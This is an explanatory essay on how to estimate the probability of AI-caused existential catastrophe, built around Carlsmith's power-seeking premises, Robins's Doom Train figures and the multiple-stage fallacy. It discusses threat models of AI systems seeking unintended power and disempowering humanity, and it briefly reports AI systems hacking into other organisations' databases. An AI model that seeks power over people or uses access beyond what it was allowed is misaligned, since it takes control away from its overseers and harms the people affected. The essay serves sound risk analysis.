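# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe: from an inside view to an all-things-considered number

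## What the two estimates are and the probability rules they use

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers, and many people who follow their work, think that advanced AI could cause one. They often state how likely they think this is as a single percentage, called "P(doom)". Nobody can calculate that percentage from past cases, because there haven't been any. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) says that experts rely on best guesses because they lack empirical evidence. The percentages are therefore degrees of belief, and their reliability depends on the reasoning behind them.

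Many people who hold such a belief have two estimates of its probability. In June 2025 Liam Robins, a blogger with no technical background in AI, estimated the chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. He split the catastrophe into separate claims, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities to get 30.63%. He then lowered his estimate for the same event and date to 2.76% because past predictions of doom had failed, skilled forecasters put the risk far lower, and the people building and governing AI seemed calm. By August 2026 he had revised the two figures to 42.22% and 17.42% and rejected his earlier way of adjusting (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). He there gives the 2025 figures as 37.5% and 3.38%, which do not match the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. His figures are not authoritative on the size of the risk, but they are useful because he wrote down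 every step and later retracted some of them.

### Why one person keeps two numbers

Robins's first figure is an inside-view estimate, the probability a person reaches from their own model of how the event would happen, before deferring to anyone. His second is an all-things-considered estimate, the probability he would use to make decisions, such as how much to spend on prevention, after accounting for other people's views and the chance that his own model is wrong. He can hold both without contradiction because the first is the result of one line of reasoning and only the second is his settled belief.

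Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives a good reason to keep the first number after forming the second. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and Beatrice, an equally good judge, thinks it is 40% likely. After hearing Adam's figure, Beatrice moves to 60% and from then on reports only that. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, then averages the three numbers he has, 80%, 60% and 40%, and gets 60%. But their separate judgements were 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times and has no way of noticing it. If Beatrice had said "40% by my lights, 60% all things considered", he could have used her 40%.

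Lewis concludes from this that the inside view, which a person should not act on, is usually the more helpful estimate to publish, while the all-things-considered estimate, which they should act on, is mostly for private use. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* preferred that people publish both, or failing that the inside view alone, and ranked the all-things-considered estimate alone last. That ranking seems right for AI risk, where people trade percentages in conversation and a listener who hears "5%" often cannot tell whether the speaker formed that judgement independently or is repeating someone else's.

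Another reason to keep the inside view is that if everybody deferred, nobody would find the errors in the view they were deferring to. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who reaches his conclusions about macroeconomic models independently of the consensus and thinks it important that people like him do so. Yet Sumner also says that if he were dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy and not his own. Lewis himself thinks other people's opinions should far outweigh one's own in nearly every case. That is a much stronger and contested claim, and the case for keeping two numbers does not depend on it.

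### Where the words come from

The phrase "inside view" began in research on planning. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two kinds of evidence for forecasting. Singular evidence concerns the case at hand, while distributional evidence concerns how similar cases turned out. They found that people rely on singular evidence and neglect distributional evidence. Their proposed correction starts with choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to use for comparison.

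Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed over-optimistic forecasts on an inside view that anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. Their main example, reprinted in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, is a team that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a school curriculum in Israel. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other teams at a similar stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had all taken seven to ten years to finish. When asked whether this team had any advantage over the others, he said it was slightly below average. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

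The expert belonged to the team, so presumably he had just written down a figure of 30 months or less himself. He had both estimates in his head but had never compared them. He also looked at what had happened to similar projects without deferring to anyone. An outside view originally meant only an estimate based on how similar cases turned out.

Writers on rationality blogs developed a different distinction, between a person's own reading of the evidence and what they believe after considering other people's views. Commenters on Lewis's essay trace it to a 2008 post by Hal Finney on the blog Overcoming Bias, and say that people in their circles call the two "impressions" and "beliefs". Others use "independent impression" for the view a person would hold if they deferred to no one, which is roughly what Lewis means by "by my lights".

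Over time people conflated the two distinctions, and "outside view" came to cover almost anything that led a forecaster to depart from their own model. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed examples from his memory of hundreds of conversations. Besides reference classes, they include extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, deferring to a crowd, and the sense that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears on both this list and his matching list for "inside view". He guessed that perhaps a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. Reference classes have a good record in forecasting research, and he worried that hunches called "outside views" gain some undeserved credibility from that record. He wanted people to drop both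 terms and say which method they had used.

In the discussion below *Taboo "Outside View"*, a later reviewer disagreed with Kokotajlo. The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views valuable in practice and thought it was enough to ask speakers what they meant. Another reader kept the terms for a broad difference in style between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his own.

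The complaint is strong for AI risk, because there are no good reference classes. Kokotajlo opens with someone's remark that, since no one has ever watched AI overtake human abilities, we must rely on the outside view to understand it. He answers that this is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if we had many past cases to look at.

A commenter on Lewis's essay, describing how people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk, suggested a three-stage split that clears up most of the confusion. A person starts with their model's output, then adjusts it for reference classes and for the chance that the model is wrong, and only then takes other people's views into account. Robins's 2025 adjustments belong to different stages, though he used the same arithmetic for both. Adjusting for the record of failed doomsday predictions takes an outside view in the original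 sense, while adjusting for skilled forecasters' low numbers is deference.

### The rules of probability

That arithmetic uses a few rules, which are easier to see in an example with undisputed facts. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 have an illness. A test is positive for 90% of people with the illness and 10% of people without it.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 180 | 20 | 200 |
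| Healthy | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given B. Here P(positive | ill), the share of ill people who test positive, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. P(ill | positive), the share of people testing positive who are ill, is 180 out of 260, or about 69%. Confusing the two is one of the most common mistakes in the subject.

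The chain rule gives the probability that several things are all true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chance that a random member of the group is ill and tests positive is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If a hospital admits half of the people who are ill and test positive, the chance of being ill, testing positive and being admitted is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9%. The rule is exact, but each probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier statements being true. Multiplying 20% by the overall rate of positive tests, 26%, would wrongly give 5.2% for the first two steps instead of 18%.

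Odds are another way of writing a probability. They are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds = p / (1 − p)  and, going back,  p = odds / (1 + odds)

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 99% is odds of 99. Odds and probability are nearly equal for rare events (1% is odds of 0.0101), but the gap widens as the probability grows, and at 30% the odds are 0.43.

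Odds matter because they make learning from evidence a single multiplication. A Bayes factor is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. The formula follows from the chain rule. The probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence equals P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence). The probability that it is false given the evidence has the same form, with "not hypothesis" in place of "hypothesis". Dividing the first by the second cancels P(evidence) and leaves the prior odds times the Bayes factor.

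For a positive test, the factor is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The prior odds of 0.25 become 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, as in the table. For a negative test, the factor is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, and the probability of illness falls to 2.7%, which matches the table's 20 out of 740. A factor of 1 means the evidence is equally likely whether or not the person is ill, so the odds stay the same.

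The factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the probability by mistake gives an obviously wrong answer after a positive test, since 20% times 9 is 180%. When the factor is below 1, the mistake can go unnoticed, because a ninth of 20% is 2.2%, which is close to the correct 2.7%. But if the person had started at 80%, the correct answer after a negative test would be 31%, and multiplying the probability would give 9%.

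A second test needs its own factor, calculated given the first result. If a laboratory repeats the same flawed test on the same blood sample, the second result will mostly match the first regardless of the patient's condition, so its factor will be close to 1.

The last rule is that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Before the test, a member of the group has a 26% chance of ending up at 69% and a 74% chance of ending up at 2.7%. Weighted by their chances, those two figures average 20%, which is where the person started. A person can expect to change their mind, but the rises and falls they expect must cancel out on average. Anyone who is sure that next year's evidence will raise their estimate of AI risk should raise it now. But a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise, so a series of small falls doesn't break the rule.

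A big jump in an estimate does not prove that someone reasoned badly. The principle applies to a person who updates on new evidence using a fixed and consistent method. By his own account, Robins moved from 2.76% to 17.42% mostly because he changed his method, and the principle cannot be used to predict how often that will happen.

### The event and the deadline

These rules apply only to definite statements, and "AI doom" becomes one only when someone specifies which outcomes count and by when. Robins notes that some people mean only extinction, while others include any outcome that makes human life significantly and irreversibly worse, such as a permanent dictatorship. Someone who expects AI to take permanent control but leave most people alive would therefore give doom a high probability under the broad definition and a low one under the narrow definition.

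The deadline can matter just as much. Robins cites a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026 among superforecasters, people selected for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, so changing only the deadline raised the estimate 24-fold. This event also differs from doom, since humanity could lose a tenth of its people and recover, or permanently lose control of its future with few deaths.

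Some estimates are also conditional. A person may mean the chance of catastrophe given that someone builds AI more capable than humans at every significant mental task. If they put that chance at 10%, and think there is a 50% chance that someone builds such AI before the deadline, the chain rule gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by that route. They could honestly give either number as their P(doom), and a listener who doesn't know about the condition will think the two numbers reflect a disagreement.

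## Breaking the catastrophe into claims and multiplying

Many people arrive at their first P(doom) by naming a percentage that feels about right. A more careful way to form an inside view is to split the catastrophe into component claims, estimate the probability of each one, and combine the estimates. This takes five steps:

1. Fix the event and the deadline.
2. List the claims that would have to be true for the event to happen, in an order where each claim builds on the ones before it.
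3. Estimate each claim's probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each route to the event.
5. Add the routes together, if there is more than one.

The answer is only as good as the estimates in step 3. But it is easier to think about whether companies will have strong reasons to build a certain kind of AI than about the probability of doom as a whole. Two people whose totals differ can also go through the list to find the claim they disagree about.

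The first step is to choose which outcome to estimate, and that choice changes every later step. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an interactive argument tree with one label for the danger and another for the number of years. If a user switches the danger from "everyone dies" to someone deploying a bioweapon, every question in the tree then concerns a different event. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence over the future. They point out that these outcomes can overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures twice. They also say that every step towards an outcome needs its own argument. Good evidence that AI could cause a disaster, for example, is not evidence that humanity would fail to recover from it.

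### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the best-known estimates of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers only one type of scenario, in which, by 2070, AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control.

He had in mind what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to understand what they would gain by having power over people.

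| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
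| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and called it highly unstable. No single premise makes the result small, since he thought four of the six were more likely than not and put the other two at 40% each.

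The fifth premise shows how much judgement goes into one row. Carlsmith did not think an AI that sought power would necessarily get it. He expected people to respond to serious incidents with product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he noted that several countries had cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But he also pointed to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s. Competition could also push cautious developers to deploy systems they knew were risky. Someone could accept all these considerations and still choose 20% or 60% instead of 40%, which would halve the total or raise it by half.

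The fourth premise shows why the estimates must be conditional. Its 65% applies only if safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If the chance of damaging power-seeking were only 5% otherwise, the average over both cases would be 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 29%. Putting 29% in the fourth row would double-count the possibility that safety is easy, lowering the total from 5.1% to 2.3%.

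Carlsmith said his probabilities already included some outside-view considerations, in a hazy way. His 5% is therefore not a pure inside view, and lowering it for the same considerations would count them twice.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't give new figures for the six premises, but modest changes could explain the increase. Raising the first five from 65% to 75%, 80% to 92%, 40% to 46%, 65% to 75%, and 40% to 46% would double the overall probability. Small changes in the same direction compound when probabilities are multiplied, which is one reason to distrust the final digits of any such estimate.

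### Adding a second route

Carlsmith was explicit that his scenario is only one way AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. To get the total risk from AI, one has to estimate the probability of the other ways too and add them. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, did a simple version of this. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 percentage points were for takeovers by AI systems that humans build, which leaves 7 for takeovers that happen some other way.

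The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, drew a decision tree with two routes to doom and wrote out the formula. The tree has four junctions:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the probability that this AI then takes over the most important decisions.
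- p₃ is the probability that an AI which has taken over is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI whose goals start out well aligned cannot correct them when circumstances change.

People can reach doom through an AI that is misaligned from the start, or through one that begins well and later goes wrong:

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

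If all four probabilities are 50%, the first product is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, so the total is 18.75%. The factor (1 − p₃) limits the second product to futures in which the AI starts well aligned. Without it, the total would be 25%, because some futures would be counted twice.

Growiec and Prettner also show how little the total says about the beliefs behind it. A person at 50% on everything ends up near 20%. So does a person who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, gives it a 30% chance of taking over, and then thinks it 30% likely to be misaligned and 50% likely to be uncorrectable if it isn't. The first person mostly expects to survive because the technology may not arrive in time, and the second because humans will probably stay in charge. They would presumably want different policies. (These are the economists' own illustrations. They knew of no experts who had given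 estimates for the four junctions.)

### The Doom Train

Robins, the blogger whose estimate went from 2.76% to 17.42%, worked from the opposite direction. In June 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, who runs the show Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%. Shapira had prepared a "Doom Train" for the debate, a list of 11 claims that contradict the case for doom. Accepting a claim means getting off the train at that stop, and anyone who rejects all 11 should expect doom.

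Robins gave each claim a probability. The table lists his original figures, his revised figures from later that month, and the figures from August 2026.

| Reason to reject doom | June 2025 | June 2025, revised | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
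| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5–6. AI development is safe, and its pace is manageable | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
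| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| **Inside-view P(doom)** | **30.63%** | **37.5%** | **42.22%** |

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that outperforms humans at all significant cognitive tasks, and "soon" means by 2040. Superalignment is the task of making an AI that is much smarter than humans follow its creators' wishes.

Robins had to rework several claims before he could put numbers on them. He found "we have a safe AI development process" too vague, so he replaced it with the claim that humans would detect a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over. He thought the claim about a manageable pace of progress was nearly the same, so he merged the two. He didn't give the last claim a number because predicting the future is as hard for optimists as it is for pessimists.

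He also split the claim that AI won't try to conquer the universe into three possibilities. The AI might have no goals of its own (2%), it might share human goals without anyone making a special effort (40%), or it might have different goals but no wish to expand (8%). Only one of these can be true of a given AI, so he was right to add them to get 50%.

Robins presented his estimate as the chance of doom by 2040, but only the first of his claims has a date in it. His inside-view total is therefore the chance of doom, at any time, from an AGI built by 2040. He thought a long gap between AGI and superintelligence was plausible, but set it aside because it would change only when doom came, not whether it did. If there is any real chance of such a gap, the chance of doom by 2040 must be lower than his total.

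Many of the inputs were admitted guesses. Robins said that whether intelligence leads to morality was well outside his expertise, and he described his 80% estimate for peace as "based on vibes".

Robins made the larger revision in June 2025 after reading a paper on misaligned AI agents by Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. When he and Shapira debated again, in an episode that Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins said that three weeks earlier he had put the probability that an AI would share human goals by default at 40%. After reading the paper, he put it at 15%. That halved his estimate of the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe, from 50% to 25%, and raised his inside view from 30.63% to about 37.5%. This revision is why there are two sets of figures for June 2025.

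In the same episode they found a real disagreement over an old question in moral philosophy, whether intelligence yields moral goodness. Robins gave the idea 30% and Shapira gave it 2%. Robins argued that smarter animals and more advanced societies seem to behave more morally, so a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover moral truths and act on them. Shapira replied that some psychopaths are more intelligent than nearly everyone else and never change. He thought evolution had made humans moral because cooperation usually pays, and an AI trained in other ways would not face the same pressures. Robins said he could imagine someone arguing him down to 20% or 15%, but he wanted to hear from a defender of the idea first. Using 2% instead of 30% in Robins's revised June calculation would have raised the total from 37.5% to about 46%, close to Shapira's own number, so this claim explains most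 of the gap between their inside views.

Shapira did not think the numbers should carry much weight. He warned that he had not designed the stops as independent events whose probabilities could be multiplied, and guessed that a proper model would need something like 11,000 stops. The chain rule doesn't require independence, as long as each estimate takes the earlier ones into account, but this is hard to do with the Doom Train. Someone who has assumed that intelligence does not make an AI good should be less confident that it will share human goals by default. When Shapira asked about the overlap, Robins distinguished alignment by default from alignment through deliberate effort, but he did not say whether he had lowered any figure because of an earlier one.

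### One list of inputs, three answers

The probabilities of individual claims don't determine a total until someone decides how the claims are related. Robins's original June 2025 figures show how much the total can depend on that decision.

The simplest approach is to treat the list as a chain in which every reason to reject doom has to fail. A 15% chance that AGI isn't coming soon becomes an 85% chance that it is, and so on. Leaving out the claim about peace, the calculation is:

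0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 18.5%

Robins's 80% for peace is the chance that things go well if humans have an aligned superintelligence. This chain describes what happens if they don't, so peace does not belong in it.

One reader of the June 2025 post put a range of uncertainty around each of Robins's numbers and multiplied them all, getting about 2%, with a 90% range from 1.2% to 2.9%. The calculation had two structural mistakes. First, it included both the 50% chance that AI will try to conquer the universe and the three possibilities Robins had used to work out that 50%. Removing the duplicates raises the answer to 3.7%. Second, the reader multiplied by both the 80% chance that humans don't solve superalignment and the 20% chance that there is no peace after they do, so doom would require superalignment to both fail and succeed. Removing the 20% brings the answer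 back to 18.5%.

The reader's range was nowhere near 18.5%. It covered errors in the individual probabilities but not in how the reader combined them. The reader suspected that the range was too narrow and mentioned mistakes in the argument as one possible reason.

Robins's own total of 30.63% is higher than the simple chain because he used a flowchart with two routes to doom. The structure below is inferred from his published numbers. It begins with the 84.15% chance (0.85 × 0.99) that AGI arrives by 2040 and AI can go far beyond human intelligence. Given both, the chance that the AI is a physical threat, is not good by nature, tries to conquer the universe and remains unaligned is 27.72% (0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80). The chance that at least one of those four is false is 72.28%.

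| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2040, or AI cannot go far beyond humans | 1 − 0.8415 | 15.85% |
| AI does not try to seize control, or cannot, and people enjoy peace | 0.8415 × 0.7228 × 0.80 | 48.66% |
| AI does not try to seize control, or cannot, but there is no peace: **doom** | 0.8415 × 0.7228 × 0.20 | 12.16% |
| Hostile superintelligence, but humans stop it or it spares them | 0.8415 × 0.2772 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.99) | 4.85% |
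| Hostile superintelligence that humans do not stop and that does not spare them: **doom** | 0.8415 × 0.2772 × 0.80 × 0.99 | 18.47% |

The two rows that end in doom add up to 30.63%. The same structure gives 37.5% with the revised June figures and 42.22% with those of August 2026. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins puts the probability of coming close to doom and escaping, the fourth row of the table, at 7.28% with the revised 2025 figures and 14.58% with the 2026 figures. The reconstruction matches both. It would be surprising if a different tree fitted all five numbers.

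If the reconstruction is right, about two-fifths of the original 30.63% came from futures in which no AI seizes control. In such a future, a dictator could still use an obedient superintelligence to stay in power for good. In the recorded debate, Shapira described a case where two countries each have an aligned superintelligence and the one slightly ahead decides to strike first and take permanent control. Robins thought that whoever got superintelligence first would dominate, and would probably treat everyone else tolerably well.

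But 12.16% looks too high even on his own assumptions. In June 2025 he defined the 80% as the chance that a utopian future follows, given an aligned superintelligence. The other 20% includes futures that are merely mediocre, but he counted all of it as doom. He also applied the 20% to cases where the AI is not aligned but is harmless for another reason, such as because it doesn't try to expand. If he had applied it only where a superintelligence shares human goals, whether by default or through human effort, this route would have contributed 5.8 points and the total would have been about 24%.

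### What changed by August 2026

A year later Robins changed three of his revised June estimates. The effects below are rough because they come from changing the estimates one at a time, in the order of the list, and another order would change their sizes somewhat, though not their directions. He cut the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, after a year of rapid progress in AI agents and AI-driven mathematics, which raises the total from 37.5% to 42%. He halved the chance that intelligence yields moral goodness, from 30% to 15%, which raises the total to 46.9%. He also raised the chance that humans would detect and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%, which lowers the total to 42.2%.

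So the inside-view estimate rose by less than five points even though Robins had changed his mind quite a lot. He made the second change partly because his philosophical views had shifted and partly because more intelligent AI systems had still done things that they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. He called this evidence fairly weak. He made the optimistic change because of the same kind of incident. People who work on AI safety had long feared that AI might go from harmless to catastrophic in a single jump, leaving no time to respond. Instead there had been several serious but limited incidents, and both companies and governments had reacted to them. Robins still thought it more likely than not that developers would fail to stop a rogue superintelligence.

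These changes also doubled the probability of a narrow escape, from 7.28% to 14.58%, which the total doesn't show. In August 2026 Robins put the chance that a superintelligence would try to take control from humans at 47%, up from 35% in the revised June figures. He had become much more worried that the danger would arise and somewhat more hopeful that people would deal with it.

### Listing the ways to survive

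Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step toward a catastrophe, while the Doom Train lists things that could prevent one. *AI Survival Stories*, a paper by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, also starts with prevention and describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would.

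In a single chain, this makes no difference to the mathematics. A 35% chance that nobody can build an APS system by 2070 is the same as a 65% chance that somebody can. The probability of doom is the product of the chances that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of four stories has a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%.

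The wording can still affect the numbers people choose. Someone given six steps to disaster may assign each a moderate probability and end up with a very small product, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. If the list instead contains ways disaster might be avoided, each can be easy to dismiss. Robins gave 1% to three of his ten numbered claims, and might have given less extreme estimates if someone had asked him for the chance that AI becomes a physical threat. Estimating a claim in both forms, on different days, is an easy way to check whether the wording influenced the answer.

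The two approaches also differ in how they count unlisted futures. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps leading to one kind of catastrophe, so his 5% excludes every other kind. Reading that figure as the total risk from AI counts those other catastrophes as survival. The Doom Train makes the opposite error, because it counts every future in which the listed reasons against doom fail as doom, even if something unlisted saves humanity. Adding a stop called "something else prevents it" would allow for such futures. Giving this stop a 10% chance would lower the probability of the hostile-superintelligence route in Robins's original calculation from 18.5% to 16.6%.

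Growiec and Prettner avoid this by making every junction a yes-or-no question and including the survival routes. Humanity survives if transformative AI doesn't arrive (1 − p₁), if it arrives but does not take over (p₁ × (1 − p₂)), or if it takes over and is both well aligned and correctable (p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)). With every probability at 50%, these come to 50%, 25% and 6.25%. Adding the 18.75% for doom gives 100%, so the tree covers every future. The drawback is that the questions are very broad. For instance, the tree has no separate branch for a dictator who uses an obedient AI to rule forever, so that future counts as survival because no AI has taken over.

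## Checking the multiplied number for structural errors

A multiplied estimate can be badly wrong even when every input is reasonable. Adjusting it later for bias or other people's views will not fix a structural error, so it makes sense to first check how the estimate was put together.

### The number of stages

Five claims at 90% each multiply to 59%, and ten multiply to 35%. If the ten are just the five split in half, the product should still be 59%. Each half of a 90% claim should get about 95%, but people who are comfortable writing "90%" tend to write it again for the halves. The error grows with the number of steps. Suppose the correct probability of some outcome is 90% and a sceptic divides it into 24 steps. Each step now needs a probability of about 99.6% to preserve the total. A reader who gives each step a confident-sounding 95% ends up at 29%.

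Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25%.

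Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes. First, people fail to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages, or they adjust it too little because it is hard to imagine how much a surprising success would change their minds. Second, they forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. Third, they favour middling probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can push any total towards zero by adding stages. He advised against this style of reasoning altogether.

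The Trump example doesn't justify advice that strong. A later wiki article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, concedes that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, and places the likely error in the last two stages. Keeping Silver's 6.25% for the first four stages and using the market's 74% for the last two gives 4.6%, which is about three times his product but still low. The 74% is probably too high for an August forecast, since traders in March had months of news that Silver didn't.

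Multiplying is a valid step, although the name suggests it is the mistake. A conjunction can never be more likely than its least likely part. People often judge otherwise when a detailed story sounds plausible, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith, whose six premises multiplied to about 5%, discussed Yudkowsky's three worries in his report and replied that using very few premises, or guessing the total directly, can hide how many separate things have to be true.

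Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive a person frozen at death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along. He added that businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by estimating each step of the process, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time. This evidence is anecdotal, and businesses can measure their steps, while nobody can measure the steps to an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky's two examples are not much evidence against the method either.

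The same dispute arose over Carlsmith's 5%. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was the main methodological reason his probability was higher. He also worried that people in the effective altruism movement tended to publish low numbers, partly to avoid sounding alarmist. Carlsmith doubted that the method was to blame. He expected that people who disliked his total would reject his individual probabilities rather than the multiplication.

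Nate Soares (2021) tested this in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith had compressed his six premises into three in an appendix, and Soares assigned his own probabilities to those three.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
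| Dangerous ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | **4.6%** | **77%** |

Both columns have three stages, so the number of stages cannot explain a 17-fold gap. Most of the gap comes from the last two rows. Carlsmith's prediction fits this case well, although Soares thought 77% was slightly too low, partly because he had not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy in his quick estimates.

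A total that changes when someone merges or splits claims, without changing their mind about anything, is a sign of a structural error. To fix it, the forecaster can estimate both a short and a long version of the argument, then find the stage where the estimates differ. Carlsmith's three-premise total is close to his original 5.1%, but he deliberately made the two versions consistent, so a better test would be an estimate of the short version by someone who had not seen the long one.

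### Dependence between claims

Two claims that are each 50% likely can both be true with any probability from 0% to 50%. If the claims are that a coin will land heads and that the same coin will land tails, the answer is 0%. If they are the same claim in different words, it is 50%. Only for unrelated claims, such as heads on two separate coins, is it 25%. In general:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

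If five claims are each 90% likely, the probability that all of them are true can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The 59% figure assumes the claims are independent. For ten such claims, the range is 0% to 90%.

The claims in an argument about AI are rarely unrelated, because the same facts bear on several of them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to make safe. If it is hard, each of three safeguards will fail with a probability of 90%. If it is easy, each will fail with a probability of 10%. Taken alone, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is an average over the two cases:

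0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The chain rule gives the same result with the correct conditional probabilities. The first safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Its failure is strong evidence that the problem is hard, so the second then has an 82% chance of failing and, if it fails too, the third has an 89% chance. Someone who understood the rule but raised the later figures only to 60% would get 18%, half the right answer.

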